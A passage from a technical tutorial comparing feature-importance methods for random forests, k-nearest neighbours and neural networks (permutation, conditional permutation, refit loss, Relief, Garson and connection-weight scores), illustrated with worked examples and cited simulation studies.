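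Hooker and Mentch used ten features, each spread evenly between 0 and 1. Features 1 to 5 each had a coefficient of 1, and features 6 to 10 had coefficients of 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. Features 1 and 2 had a correlation of either 0 or 0.9, and the other features were independent. For each setting, they generated 50 data sets of 2,000 cases and trained a random forest, a neural network with 20 hidden units and a linear model.

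When the features were uncorrelated, shuffling ranked them in the order of their coefficients for all three models. At a correlation of 0.9, it still did so for the linear model, but for the forest and the network it ranked features 1 and 2 above features 3, 4 and 5, and often above feature 9, which has a larger coefficient. The ranking was therefore distorted only when the features were correlated and the model was flexible.

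More data only partly corrected the ranking. In another version, Hooker and Mentch lowered the coefficients of features 1 and 2 to 0.8 and tried data sets of 100 to 5,000 cases. In small samples, even weak correlations pushed the two features up the ranking. In large samples, only strong correlations did. Counting from the least important feature, the two should have had an average rank of 4, but at high correlations their average rank never fell below 5.

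Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, repeated the original design with different software and calculated the correct scores from the true function. Without correlation, feature 1 should score 0.167. With a correlation of 0.9, plain shuffling still gave about that value for the linear model and the neural network, but a higher one for the forest. This reproduced the original result for forests but not for networks. The new networks explained about 99% of the variance in fresh data, compared with 85% for the forests. The networks had probably learned a relation so close to the true straight line that it also held outside the data.

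The correct score under conditional permutation was 0.033, a fifth of 0.167. Both scores come from the true function, so they differ because of what they measure, not because of errors in a fitted model. Hooker and colleagues likewise separate the question of whether plain shuffling is a sensible summary of a known function, which they think depends on the application, from the bias that extrapolation adds when a fitted forest replaces the true function.

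Shuffling correlated features can distort other models' scores more than a forest's. Borgonovo and colleagues also predicted house prices in 506 districts of Boston from 13 features. The most accurate of their three models was a linear regression that included products of pairs of features, yet shuffling a zoning feature called ZN added about 220 to its squared error. Predicting the average price for every district would give an error of only 84. Restricting the shuffling changed the forest's scores far less than the regression's. A forest predicts averages of training outcomes, so its predictions stay within the range of real prices even when it extrapolates.

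### Shuffling among similar cases

Conditional permutation avoids most impossible combinations. To score the number of rooms in a house, for example, it exchanges room counts only among houses of similar area. Strobl and colleagues use the forest's own tests to decide what counts as similar:

1. Find the features that are correlated with the one to be scored. In their simulation, these were the features with a correlation of at least 0.2.
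2. For each tree, collect every threshold at which it tests those features, and divide the cases at all of these thresholds. If a tree tests area at 80 and 120 square metres, this makes three groups.
3. Shuffle the room counts of the tree's out-of-bag cases within each group.
4. Calculate the average loss of accuracy as for the plain score.

They tried this on 310 short protein fragments, predicting from 104 chemical properties whether each would bind to a target. Most of the leading features stayed near the top. The property pol3, which is correlated only with properties that do not matter much, rose from 11th place to 7th. Another, h2y8, slipped from 8th to 9th, and it is highly correlated with a property that matters a great deal. These changes fit the theory, but they are small, and nobody knows the true ranking for these data.

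The groups are the method's weak point. In wide groups, rooms and area remain correlated, which may partly explain why features 3 and 4 still scored too high. In narrow groups, many cases have no other case to exchange values with, and all the scores shrink towards zero. Debeer and Strobl (2020), in *Conditional permutation importance revisited*, rewrote the procedure to choose the conditioning features separately for each tree, using a test that also detects U-shaped relations. Their version was more than ten times faster on the protein data and gave more stable scores.

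It also has a setting for how strong the evidence of a relation must be before a feature is used in the grouping. At the strictest setting, no feature is used and the result is the plain score. By default, a feature is used if the test's p-value is below 0.05, and Debeer and Strobl advise against raising this threshold above 0.2. Weak relations are easier to detect in larger data sets, so more features pass the same threshold as the data grow. Debeer and Strobl recommend trying several thresholds and watching how the ranking changes.

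Other models have no trees to supply the groups, but *Disentangled Feature Importance* (2025) describes an alternative for any model. The analyst predicts the feature from the other features and shuffles only the residuals, which are the differences between the actual and predicted values. If houses of a certain size and location have five rooms on average, a house with six has a residual of +1. If it received another house's residual of −1, its room count would become four. This works properly only if the residuals are unrelated to the other features. Mansions probably vary more in their number of rooms than studio flats do, and a studio flat that received a mansion's residual of −3 would have a negative number of rooms.

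Borgonovo and colleagues reduce that problem by converting each feature's values, according to their rank, to a normal (bell-shaped) scale. They exchange residuals on that scale and convert the results back, which keeps every value within the range of the data. They prove that the new cases follow the same distribution as the real ones if the features are jointly normal on the converted scale, but real features may not be. In the Boston regression, this method reduced the score of ZN from 220 to 0.72. A second method, which generates artificial features with the same correlations as the originals, reduced it only to 54. The two methods are supposed to estimate the same quantity, so a conditional score depends heavily on how the features are modelled.

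The choice also affects computing time. The R package from Burk and colleagues offers a fast method that assumes normal distributions and accepts only numerical features, and a slower, forest-based method that also accepts categorical features.

Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, object to both the aim of conditional permutation and its execution. In a linear model with two features of variance 1 and correlation r, a feature with coefficient b gets a conditional score proportional to b² × (1 − r²). If the correlation is 0.95 and both coefficients are 1, each feature gets 0.0975, while an independent feature with a coefficient of 0.4 gets 0.16 and ranks first. Zhu and Apley consider this fault as serious as extrapolation.

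One proposed alternative to shuffling is to make small changes to a feature. The analyst divides the feature's range into short intervals and, for each case, records how much the prediction changes when the feature moves from one end of its interval to the other. Adding up these changes across the range gives curves, and the score measures how much they vary. The altered cases stay close to real ones, and correlation does not reduce the score. In a linear model, the score depends only on the feature's coefficient and variance, as the plain permutation score does.

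### Removing a feature and training again

Refit loss involves no extrapolation, because the original and retrained models are both applied only to real cases. Hooker and Mentch prove that in a linear model with linearly related features, refit loss is half the conditional score, apart from a small estimation error. The two therefore rank features in the same order. In their ten-feature simulation, the rankings also agreed for forests and networks, allowing for chance variation.

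One study compared plain shuffling with retraining on hourly records of bicycle rentals. To retrain, it shuffled each of the 14 features in turn in the training data and grew a new forest. Shuffling a feature rather than deleting it keeps the number of features the same. Many features had similar ranks under both methods. But temperature ranked high under plain shuffling and low after retraining, presumably because other features carry much of the same information. Someone choosing features by the plain score might have kept temperature and dropped the year, even though the year was more useful to a retrained forest.

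Retraining is slow with many features, and its results are noisy because two forests differ by chance even when they use the same features. Hooker and colleagues cite evidence that adding a shuffled feature can improve predictions when the outcome is hard to predict. They therefore recommend replacing the feature with values drawn from its distribution given the other features and then retraining, which takes even longer.

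A feature with a refit loss near zero can be dropped on its own, but dropping all such features together can harm the model. In the copy example, either A or B can be removed, but removing both ruins the model's predictions. Removing one feature at a time and recalculating the refit losses after each removal avoids this problem when shortening a list of features.

### Shuffling a group, or ignoring its members' tests

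Grouped shuffling measures the combined importance of correlated features. The analyst moves their values as a block, so a house that receives another house's room count also receives that house's area. This keeps the combinations within the group realistic and takes no more computation than shuffling one feature.

For a linear model, the group's score is twice the variance of its combined contribution to the prediction. In Hooker and Mentch's design, features 1 and 2 together should score 0.63 when their correlation is 0.9, while features 3 and 4, with the same coefficients, should score 0.33. The correlated pair accounts for more of the outcome, but Hooker and Mentch note that the individual scores don't show this. If the correlation were −0.9, the two contributions would mostly cancel and the pair would score only 0.03, less than either feature alone.

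Someone has to choose the groups, and the choice affects the ranking. A large group tends to score higher just because it contains more features. Shuffling rooms and area together still creates impossible houses if the group leaves out a related feature, such as the number of bathrooms. Checking every possible pair among 23 features would require computing 253 scores.

Bénard and colleagues offer a method for forests, Sobol-MDA, that needs neither shuffling nor retraining. It is named after Sobol's measure of explained variance. To score area, the program sends each out-of-bag case down a tree as usual, but follows both branches at every test on area, so the case ends in several final groups. The program does the same with the training cases, finds those that end in all the same groups, and uses their average outcome as the new prediction. It then averages these predictions over the trees,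 measures how much the forest's squared error has risen, and divides the rise by the variance of the outcome. With enough data, the result approaches the refit loss divided by the same variance.

In a simulation by Bénard and colleagues with 200 correlated features, Sobol-MDA ranked the five relevant features in the top five places in 90% of runs. The usual tree-by-tree score never did, and neither did a method that retrained the forest without each feature in turn. The retraining method estimates the same quantity as Sobol-MDA, but it split the data into several parts, which made its scores too noisy. Sobol-MDA also takes much less computation than retraining when there are many features. However, it works only for forests, the version they analyse is for numerical outcomes, and features that nearly duplicate each other still get scores close to zero.

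### Testing whether a score depends on extrapolation

Before paying for any of these remedies, an analyst can check whether shuffling has moved the cases far from the training data. Foote and Krizanc (2025), in *TRIP*, propose a test for forests:

1. Add a feature of random numbers to the data and train the forest.
2. Shuffle the feature in question. For each altered case, calculate its average distance from the training cases that share its final group in each tree.
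3. Do the same after shuffling the random feature, which is independent of everything else and so shows how large the distances are without extrapolation.
4. Compare the two distances for each case. Swap them at random within cases many times to see how often chance produces a difference as large as the real one.

A small p-value means shuffling the feature forces the forest to extrapolate. Foote and Krizanc first tried the test on 500 cases with eight features, two of which had a correlation of 0.75. The p-values for that pair were mostly between 0.0001 and 0.0002, and the median for each of the other features was well above 0.5. The test also flagged two features that were the sine and cosine of the same angle, a relationship that a table of correlations would not have shown because their correlation is zero. In a design with two groups of three correlated features, plain shuffling ranked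 the two independent features last among the real ones, while conditional permutation ranked them first.

At a correlation of 0.25, the p-values were mostly between 0.3 and 0.8, neither clearly safe nor clearly suspect. The test also fails when there are many features, because distances in high-dimensional data all become similar. In simulations with 10 to 250 features, the p-values of correlated features rose as the number of features grew. Gene studies with thousands of features would need to combine them before using the test. Even when the test flags a score as suspect, it doesn't provide a better one.

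### The case for plain shuffling

Suppose a hospital's model averages the readings of two thermometers that always agree. One day a software fault assigns one thermometer's readings to the wrong patients. The model's squared error will rise by half the variance of temperature, as plain shuffling predicts. The conditional score and the refit loss are both zero. They correctly show that the hospital could retrain the model on one thermometer without losing accuracy, but they don't measure how much the fault harms the current model.

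Plain shuffling measures how much the fitted forest relies on each feature. Hooker and colleagues call taking the fitted model as given a "model audit", and distinguish it from their own aim of learning about the relation behind the data. In their example with the useless x₂, a positive score misrepresents that relation but correctly describes the forest, since some of its trees use x₂. Debeer and Strobl likewise treat importance as a property of the fitted forest. They therefore recommend choosing the number of candidate features at each split for accuracy, even though that number affects the scores.

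When features' effects add up without interactions, Bénard and colleagues consider plain shuffling quite suitable for listing every influential feature for experts to study, because it keeps the importance that correlated features share. In genetics, however, Debeer and Strobl note that a conditional score helps to separate a gene that causes a disease from neighbouring genes that merely accompany it.

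The defence is weakest when the altered cases could never occur. Thermometers fail, so an auditor may want to know what a model does when two of them disagree. How a model treats pregnant men matters only if an error or deliberate tampering could give it such records. If not, part of the plain score measures how the model behaves on inputs it will never receive.

Calculating both scores is often more informative than calculating only one. A high plain score with a low conditional score suggests that the model uses the feature but that other features could replace it. If TRIP also flags the feature, extrapolation may account for some of the difference. If both scores are low, the feature may be useless, or it may be one of ten copies that together matter a great deal. Grouped shuffling can distinguish these cases.

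## k-nearest neighbours: ranking features by the distance between class centroids

Vascotto, Rodriguez and colleagues write in *Beyond single-model XAI* (2025) that k-NN models "still lack a proper feature importance approach", and they propose one for single predictions. Centroid separation is a simple candidate for ranking features across the whole data set. It measures how far apart the class averages lie along each feature.

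### Computing the gaps

With two classes, the steps are:

1. Standardise every feature, using its mean and standard deviation over all the training cases.
2. Average the standardised values of each feature within each class to get the class centroids.
3. For each feature, subtract one class's average from the other's and ignore the sign. The result is the feature's gap.
4. Sort the features by their gaps.

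Suppose two equally common chia genotypes differ by 2 percentage points in both average protein and average fibre. Within each genotype, the standard deviation is 1 point for protein and 4 for fibre. Because the genotypes are equally common, each feature's overall variance is its variance within the genotypes plus a quarter of the squared difference between their averages. For protein, the overall variance is 1 + 1 = 2, so the standard deviation is 1.41 and the standardised gap between the averages is 2/1.41 = 1.41. For fibre, the variance is 16 + 1 = 17, the standard deviation is 4.12 and the gap is 0.49. Protein ranks first because the genotypes overlap much less on it.

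The overall standard deviation grows with the gap between the classes, so the standardised gap between two equally common classes cannot exceed 2. Dividing by the standard deviation within the classes instead gives 2 and 0.5, and the result has no upper limit. With two classes, both versions produce the same ranking.

With more than two classes, each pair of classes has its own gap, and the analyst has to combine them. The four chia genotypes give six gaps per feature. Suppose their standardised averages, measured from the lowest genotype, are 0, 0, 0 and 1.9 for hue and 0, 0.6, 1.2 and 1.8 for length. Length ranks first by average gap, at 1.0 against 0.95 for hue. But hue has the largest single gap, 1.9 against 1.8, and clearly separates one genotype from the rest. Hue also ranks first by average squared gap, at 1.81 against 1.20, and squared gaps have a useful meaning for k-NN.

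### Why the gap suits a distance-based classifier

k-NN works when cases of the same class tend to be closer together than cases of different classes. The squared gap measures how much one feature contributes to that difference, on average.

Take a feature with mean m₁ and variance v₁ in one class, and mean m₂ and variance v₂ in the other. Draw two cases at random and square the difference between their values. On average, the result is

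- 2v₁ if both cases come from class 1,
- 2v₂ if both come from class 2,
- v₁ + v₂ + (m₁ − m₂)² if they come from different classes.

The two same-class figures average v₁ + v₂. Subtracting that average from the figure for different classes leaves (m₁ − m₂)², the squared gap between the class means.

Squared Euclidean distance is the sum of the squared differences on each feature, so the squared gaps between class centroids also add up across features. In the chia example, standardised protein contributes an average of 1 to the squared distance between two seeds of the same genotype and 3 between seeds of different genotypes. Fibre contributes 1.88 and 2.12. The average squared distance is therefore 2.24 larger between seeds of different genotypes, and protein accounts for about nine-tenths of that difference. With several classes, the same argument holds for the squared gap averaged over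 all pairs of classes.

This is the best reason to use centroid separation with k-NN. The method also scores each feature separately, even when features are correlated. Adding a copy of protein to the data doesn't change the distance between the class centroids on the original, whereas in a forest the two columns would probably share the permutation score.

### The same ranking from correlation

For two classes, an ordinary correlation coefficient gives the same ranking. Code the classes as 1 and 0, and let p be the share of cases in class 1. The covariance between a standardised feature and this label is p(1 − p) times the signed difference between the class averages, and the standard deviation of the label is √(p(1 − p)). Dividing one by the other gives

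size of the correlation = √(p(1 − p)) × gap.

The square root is the same for every feature, so it cannot affect the ranking of the features. When the classes are equally common, it is 0.5, and the correlations are 0.71 for protein and 0.24 for fibre.

Centroid separation is thus a measure of association, and nothing in it is specific to k-NN.

### Nearest-centroid classifiers

There is a classifier that the gaps describe exactly. A nearest-centroid classifier stores only the class averages and gives a new case the label of the closest one. Let a and b be the two class averages on one feature, and x the new case's value. The squared distance to b minus the squared distance to a is

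(x − b)² − (x − a)² = 2(a − b)(x − (a + b)/2).

The classifier adds this up over the features and chooses the first class if the total is positive. The total is a weighted sum in which each feature's weight is its signed gap, a − b, and its value is measured from the midpoint between the classes. The factor of 2 doesn't affect the label. If one genotype is higher by 1.41 in protein and by 0.49 in fibre, a seed 0.5 above the midpoint in protein and 1 below it in fibre scores 1.41 × 0.5 − 0.49 × 1 = 0.22 and is given that genotype's label.

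In *Diagnosis of multiple cancer types by shrunken centroids of gene expression*, Tibshirani, Hastie and colleagues (2002) modified the nearest-centroid classifier so that it selects features. Their data recorded the activity of 2,308 genes in four types of childhood tumour, with 63 training samples and 20 test samples. The unmodified classifier mislabelled 5 of the 20 test samples. It used the gaps between centroids for all 2,308 genes, and most of those gaps were small and noisy.

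Tibshirani and colleagues' remedy, nearest shrunken centroids, starts from the difference between a class's average and the overall average for each gene. It divides this difference by its standard error plus a constant, which stops genes with hardly any variation from getting large scores by chance. It then moves every score towards zero by a fixed amount, stopping at zero. With the amount of 4.34 that they chose by cross-validation, a score of 6 becomes 1.66 and a score of −3 becomes 0. A gene whose scores are zero for all four tumour types no longer affects the label.

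The classifier kept only 43 genes and labelled all 20 test samples correctly. An earlier neural network had also made no errors, but it used 96 genes, including 27 of the 43. The number of genes kept is partly a choice. In leukaemia data, cross-validation favoured keeping about 1,000 genes, but Tibshirani and colleagues chose 21 to get a more manageable set. With those 21, the classifier made 2 errors on 34 test samples.

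When each class forms a single round cloud of the same size, the nearest-centroid boundary is the best one, and k-NN's boundary comes close to it given enough data and a suitable k. The gaps between centroids then describe k-NN fairly well too.

### When the gaps are zero and k-NN is right

k-NN looks at the closest cases, whereas a centroid averages all of them, however distant. If healthy people have a body temperature near 37 °C, and half the patients in a group have a fever of 39 °C while the others are down to 35 °C, the patients' average is also 37 °C. The gap is zero, yet k-NN could identify nearly every patient from temperature alone.

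Two features can also have no gap although k-NN needs both, like the switches of the staircase lamp. Suppose the cases form four equally large, tight clusters, centred on these points:

| Cluster | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| top right | 1 | 1 | A |
| bottom left | −1 | −1 | A |
| bottom right | 1 | −1 | B |
| top left | −1 | 1 | B |

Both classes average 0 on both features, so both gaps are 0. The nearest-centroid classifier does no better than chance, since its two centroids coincide. But if the clusters have a standard deviation of 0.1 in each direction, almost every new case has all its nearest neighbours in its own cluster, and k-NN is nearly perfect.

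Shuffling feature 1 among held-out cases gives about half of them a value from the same side as before, and these keep the right label. The rest move to a cluster of the other class and get the wrong label. Accuracy falls to about 50%, and the same happens with feature 2. Permutation importance is therefore about 0.5 for each feature, the highest score possible here. In a real sample the gaps between class centroids would not be exactly zero, but their order would be random, and a feature of random numbers could easily rank above both.

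Holz and Loew (2000), in *Design Choices and Theoretical Issues for Relative Feature Importance*, replace the centroid with a local mean, the average of the k members of a class that are closest to a given case. If k equals the size of the class, the local mean is the centroid. They tested versions of their method on 2,400 cases with three useful features and one of pure noise, in which each class had two clusters. Only versions that used Euclidean distance and measured the spread within a class around local means found the correct set of features.

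Local averages fail when nearby cases are no more likely than distant ones to share a class. On a checkerboard with a single case in each square, every case's nearest neighbours belong to the other class. But as Holz and Loew note, k-NN cannot solve that problem either.

### When the ranking is right about the data and wrong about k-NN

A useful feature can also have a large gap between its class averages but hardly affect the predictions. For example, a dataset might contain a signal with class averages of 0 and 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 within each class, plus a column of random numbers with a standard deviation of 1,000. Centroid separation standardises both features and gives the signal a score of 1.79 and the noise a score of about 0.

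Suppose someone then runs k-NN on the raw values, with 200 training cases. The signal adds an average of 4.5 to the squared distance between cases of different classes, while the noise, which ranks last, adds 2,000,000. The nearest neighbours are therefore the cases with similar noise values, so accuracy is close to 50%.

Permutation importance does not reveal this either, because accuracy is already so low that shuffling the noise cannot reduce it much. Counting how many predicted labels change does reveal it, since shuffling the noise changes about half of them and shuffling the signal changes very few. Refitting without the noise raises accuracy to about 97%, so the noise has a refit loss of roughly −47 percentage points.

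Careless scaling can have large effects on real data. In *Maximum Distance Minimization for Feature Weighting*, Hocke and Martinetz (2014) ran k-NN with k = 3 on 178 wines with 13 features. The classifier mislabelled 30.3% of test cases on the raw data and 3.9% after standardising. Centroid separation would rank the features identically for the raw and standardised classifiers, because it standardises the features itself.

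Even after standardising, each useless feature adds an average of 2 to the squared distance between any two cases, whatever their classes. If the values are normally distributed, twenty such features make the squared distance vary with a standard deviation of about 12.6. The difference in protein between the genotypes contributes only 2, so many of a seed's nearest neighbours would be seeds that happen to resemble it on useless measurements. Adding more of these features would not change the gap for protein, which would stay at 1.41.

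The score also does not depend on k. If k equals the number of training cases, k-NN gives every case the most common label and uses none of the features, but the gaps between class centroids are the same as for k = 1.

### Shuffling or dropping a feature

Measuring what k-NN relies on requires running it. To compute permutation importance, the analyst leaves the stored cases unchanged, shuffles one feature's values among held-out cases, and finds their nearest neighbours again. Ahmed and Miskov-Zivanov (2021), in *Guided assembly of cellular network models from knowledge in literature*, average the lost accuracy over repeated shuffles, and Akcura and colleagues shuffled each chia feature 20 times. The test cases must be held out because, with k = 1, a stored case would be its own nearest neighbour before the shuffle, and accuracy would start at a meaningless 100%.

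Refit loss takes unusually little computation for k-NN because there is no model to retrain. The analyst leaves the feature out of the distance and repeats the search, although a different k may then work better.

Shuffling a column of noise still leaves noise in the distances, so the column scores near zero. Dropping it removes that noise and may raise accuracy. Refit loss is therefore more useful than shuffling for deciding which columns to keep in a k-NN model. As with forests, though, each of two near-copies can seem dispensable when only one of them can be dropped.

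### Relief and ReliefF

Relief, which Kira and Rendell introduced in 1992, keeps the idea of comparing distances within and between classes but restricts it to close neighbours. Urbanowicz, Meeker and colleagues (2017), in *Relief-Based Feature Selection*, describe the procedure for two classes:

1. Set every feature's score to 0 and pick a training case.
2. Find its nearest hit, the closest other case of the same class, and its nearest miss, the closest case of the other class.
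3. For each feature, subtract the difference between the case and its hit, and add the difference between the case and its miss.
4. Repeat for m cases, dividing every change by m.

In symbols, the update for a feature is

new score = old score − diff(case, hit)/m + diff(case, miss)/m.

For a numerical feature, diff is the absolute difference between the two values divided by the feature's range. For a categorical feature, it is 0 if the values match and 1 otherwise. Scores can range from −1 to 1. A feature scores high if its values differ between similar cases of different classes and stay the same between similar cases of one class.

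Urbanowicz and colleagues work through an exclusive-or example with eight cases, one for each combination of three yes-or-no features. The class is 1 when features 1 and 2 differ, and feature 3 is irrelevant. For the case (1, 0, 1), the nearest hit is (1, 0, 0), which differs only on feature 3, so feature 3 loses a point. The nearest misses, (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 1), are equally near and differ on features 1 and 2 respectively, so those features gain half a point each. The other seven cases work the same way. The totals are 4, 4 and −8, or 0.5, 0.5 and −1 after dividing by m = 8. Centroid separation would give all three features zero.

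Relief differs from centroid separation because it compares each case only with its nearest neighbours. If the original Relief, which used squared differences, compared each case with all the others, and the classes were equally common, its score would be the squared gap derived above, apart from the scaling. Consistent with this, Urbanowicz and colleagues report that Relief loses its ability to detect interactions as the number of neighbours approaches the number of cases.

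A single neighbour can easily be misleading in noisy data, so the commonly used version, ReliefF, averages over k hits and k misses, usually with k = 10. With several classes, it takes k misses from each of the other classes and weights them by how common those classes are. It uses every training case once. Computing time grows with the square of the number of cases but only in proportion to the number of features, because ReliefF doesn't search through combinations of features.

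A high Relief score does not show whether a feature works alone or through an interaction, or which other feature it interacts with. Copies of a good feature all score well. Relief also measures distances in the data, not the accuracy of a k-NN model, and it may scale the features differently from the model. In the example with unscaled noise, dividing by the range would rank the signal first, which again describes the data correctly but not a k-NN model run on the raw values.

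### How well Relief finds the right features

In *Advancing Interaction-Sensitive Feature Selection* (2026), Kazemi-Nia, Bandhey and colleagues tested 12 variants of Relief on 2,310 simulated data sets, most of which imitated genetic data with 100 or more features. They knew which features affected the outcome and recorded where each method ranked those features. They compared the variants with a random order and with mutual information, which scores each feature's association with the class separately.

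The table gives average ranks on a scale from 1 (top) to 100. The middle column uses data in which pairs of features affect the class only in combination. The last column, which follows from the reported averages, covers features that each affect the class on their own.

| Method | Pairs that matter only together | Features with separate effects |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information | 49.6 | 1.4 |
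| ReliefF, k = 10 | 16.1 | 2.2 |
| ReliefF, k = 100 | 18.4 | 1.5 |
| SWRF, which gives closer neighbours more weight | 12.1 | 1.4 |
| MultiSWRFDB*, which also uses distant cases | 9.9 | 19.5 |
| Random order | 51.2 | 51.2 |

Mutual information was almost perfect for separate effects but no better than chance for the pairs. Centroid separation was not tested, but it would also fail on the pairs, since neither feature of a pair differs between the classes on its own. The Relief averages include some very hard data sets with few cases and much noise. ReliefF's median rank on the pairs was 3.

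Choosing k involves a trade-off, because ReliefF was better at finding separate effects with 100 neighbours and better at finding pairs of features with 10. For combinations of three features, the methods that used few neighbours did best, and those that also used distant cases failed. With 1,600 cases, no variant reliably found combinations of four or five features. With 100,000 features, no variant consistently placed both members of a pair even in the top quarter of the ranking, while mutual information still found single effects perfectly.

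These data sets favour Relief in one respect, because Kazemi-Nia and colleagues mostly simulated pure interactions, in which neither feature has any effect of its own. They chose these because they are the hardest to detect. Features that interact in real data often have some separate effect too, which centroid separation could detect. Computing both scores is sensible, because a feature with a small gap between centroids and a high Relief score is a good candidate for an interaction, or for a pattern such as the one with body temperature.

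### Learning the weights of the distance

Plain k-NN gives every standardised feature the same weight. A more elaborate version uses the distance

d² = w₁(x₁ − y₁)² + w₂(x₂ − y₂)² + …

between cases x and y, and learns the weights from the training data. A feature with a weight of zero has no influence on which cases are neighbours, so the weights give a ranking that belongs to the classifier itself.

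The difficulty is that k-NN's accuracy changes in jumps. A slight change in a weight usually leaves all the neighbours as they were, and occasionally swaps one and flips a label, so a program cannot improve the weights by following small gains. Goldberger, Roweis and colleagues, in *Neighbourhood Components Analysis*, solve this with "soft" neighbours. Each case i picks another case j at random, with probability

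p(i, j) = exp(−d²(i, j)) / sum of exp(−d²(i, k)) over all other cases k,

and takes its label. The method adjusts the weights to maximise the number of training cases that would get the right label on average.

Suppose a case has two possible neighbours, one of its own class at a squared distance of 1 and one of the other class at 3. The method picks the neighbour of the same class with a probability of 0.88. If the other neighbour differs from the case mainly on protein, raising protein's weight might increase its squared distance from 3 to 6, and the probability would rise to 0.99. Making all the weights larger concentrates the choice on the closest cases, so the method in effect also learns how many neighbours to use.

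Goldberger and colleagues demonstrate their method on five classes arranged in concentric rings, with a third feature of pure noise. The centroids of the rings coincide, so the distance between them would not show that the two features defining the rings matter. Plain distance also does badly if the noise varies enough. Their method recovered the rings and filtered out the noise.

In its general form, the method learns mixtures of features, so it doesn't give each feature its own weight. Ranking the features requires the restricted form, which learns a single weight per feature. Even then, the weights may not be unique. If two columns are identical, only the sum of their weights affects the distance, so weights of 1 and 0 give the same classifier as 0.5 and 0.5. Training can also reach different solutions from different starting points.

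Hocke and Martinetz propose another way to learn weights. Theirs makes the largest distance between two cases of the same class as small as possible, while keeping cases of different classes at least 1 apart. A "soft" version tolerates exceptions. They compared it with weights from Relief by running k-NN with k = 3 on 50 divisions of each data set into training and test cases:

| Data | Raw, no weights | Standardised, no weights | Standardised, Relief weights | Standardised, soft weights of Hocke and Martinetz |
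|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 30.3% | 3.9% | 3.4% | 2.1% |
| Breast cancer | 39.2% | 3.6% | 3.4% | 2.8% |
| Diabetes | 30.0% | 26.7% | 26.9% | 26.5% |
| Parkinson's disease | 14.7% | 9.1% | 5.7% | 9.6% |
| Wheat seeds | 11.9% | 8.1% | 10.2% | 7.0% |
| Iris flowers | 3.9% | 5.4% | 4.9% | 4.0% |

The figures are errors on test cases. Standardising made by far the largest difference, though it slightly worsened the iris results. Learned weights usually helped little, and many of the differences are smaller than the variation between divisions of the data, which was one to five percentage points. So a ranking from learned weights may describe a classifier that is hardly better than plain k-NN.

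Relief's weights helped most on the Parkinson's data and made results worse on the seeds data. They also depended on the initial scaling. On the raw wine data, k-NN with Relief weights had an error of 32.8%, worse than with no weights, because Relief had chosen its neighbours by the raw distances. Hocke and Martinetz's soft weights gave an error of 2.1% with or without standardising, since their method compares all pairs of cases and needs no initial neighbours.

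### Using k-NN to test a ranking

Weighted k-NN can also test importance scores from other methods. *Feature Ranking for Semi-supervised Learning* (Petković, Džeroski and Kocev, 2020) used such scores as weights in k-NN and compared the predictions on 38 data sets in which some cases had no labels. For classification, and for related tasks in which a case can have several labels, scores from random forests gave better predictions than scores from Relief. Relief bases its scores on nearest neighbours, so a neighbour-based score is not necessarily the best one for weighting k-NN.

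Slavkov and colleagues propose a test that needs no weights. The analyst trains a model on the top-ranked feature, then on the top two, the top three and so on, and plots the accuracy. The analyst then plots a second curve, starting with the bottom-ranked feature and adding features in reverse order. In a good ranking, the first curve rises quickly and the second stays low until it reaches the useful features.

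On the four clusters with eight noise features added, this test would show that centroid separation ranks the features poorly. The two useful features would be ranked at random among the ten, and k-NN's accuracy would stay near 50% until the set included both. If both happened to rank near the bottom, the second curve would rise almost at once.

### Explaining a single k-NN prediction

When cases have hundreds of features, seeing a case's nearest neighbours does not reveal which features made them neighbours. People often regard k-NN as easy to explain because it can show the stored cases behind a prediction, but Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors*, call this view "overly simplistic".

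A k-NN label can be explained in terms of features in two ways. One is a sufficient reason, a set of the case's feature values that guarantees its label whatever the other values are. The other is a counterfactual, a case with a different label, preferably as close as possible to the original. In one example, k-NN with k = 1 labels an image of 784 black or white pixels as a 4, and changing 13 pixels, which show where the two digits differ, is enough to change the label to 9.

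Such explanations can be hard to compute. Barceló and colleagues prove that finding the smallest sufficient reason is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case as the number of features grows. Finding a close counterfactual is feasible for Euclidean distance when k is fixed, but hard for distances that add up absolute differences. Their programs still explained predictions for k = 1 in under two minutes on data with hundreds of features and thousands of cases.

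One of their small examples can be read as a bank's rule to lend only to applicants who have a steady income and either savings or a guarantor. For an applicant with none of the three, the lack of income is a sufficient reason for refusal, and so is the lack of both savings and a guarantor. A ranking could put income first, but it would not show that the applicant would still be refused after gaining a steady income.

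## Neural networks: ranking features by the size of their weights

A trained neural network consists almost entirely of weights. Each input has one weight for every hidden unit, so a network with the 23 chia features and ten hidden units has 230 weights in its first layer alone. Researchers reduce these to one number per feature in several ways, all based on the fact that an input with a large weight can greatly change a hidden unit's sum. Whether that change affects the output depends on the rest of the network.

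### The formulas

For a network with one hidden layer and one output, let w(i, h) be the weight from input i to hidden unit h, and let v(h) be the weight from that hidden unit to the output. Vertical bars denote absolute values.

The simplest score adds up the sizes of the weights leaving an input:

summed absolute weights of input i = |w(i, 1)| + |w(i, 2)| + …

with one term for each hidden unit. *MOTGNN* (2025), which describes a network for diagnosing disease from several kinds of molecular data, scores features this way, counting only the connections that its map of related features allows.

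G. David Garson proposed a different score in 1991. It divides each hidden unit among the inputs in proportion to the sizes of their weights, so that the shares in each unit add up to 100%:

share of input i in unit h = |w(i, h)| / (|w(1, h)| + |w(2, h)| + …).

An input's score is its average share over all the hidden units. A unit with large weights therefore counts no more than a unit with small ones, whereas summing the weights gives it more influence.

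Olden and Jackson introduced the connection-weight product in 2002. It follows each path from an input through a hidden unit to the output, multiplies the two weights along the path, and adds up the results with their signs:

connection-weight product of input i = w(i, 1) × v(1) + w(i, 2) × v(2) + …

A positive product suggests that raising the input raises the output, and a negative one suggests that raising the input lowers it. The ranking uses the absolute value of each product. The chart from NeuralNetTools, an R package that computes these scores, instead orders the inputs from the most negative product to the most positive, so the most important input may be at either end.

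### A worked example

Suppose a network has two inputs, a and b, which both lie between −1 and 1. Its hidden units are

relu(2a + b + 3) and relu(2a − b + 3),

where relu is the function that replaces negative values with zero. The output weights are 1 and −1, so the output is the first unit minus the second.

| Score | Input a | Input b |
|---|---|---|
| Summed absolute weights | 2 + 2 = 4 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
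| Garson | (2/3 + 2/3)/2 = 67% | (1/3 + 1/3)/2 = 33% |
| Connection-weight product | 2 × 1 + 2 × (−1) = 0 | 1 × 1 + (−1) × (−1) = 2 |

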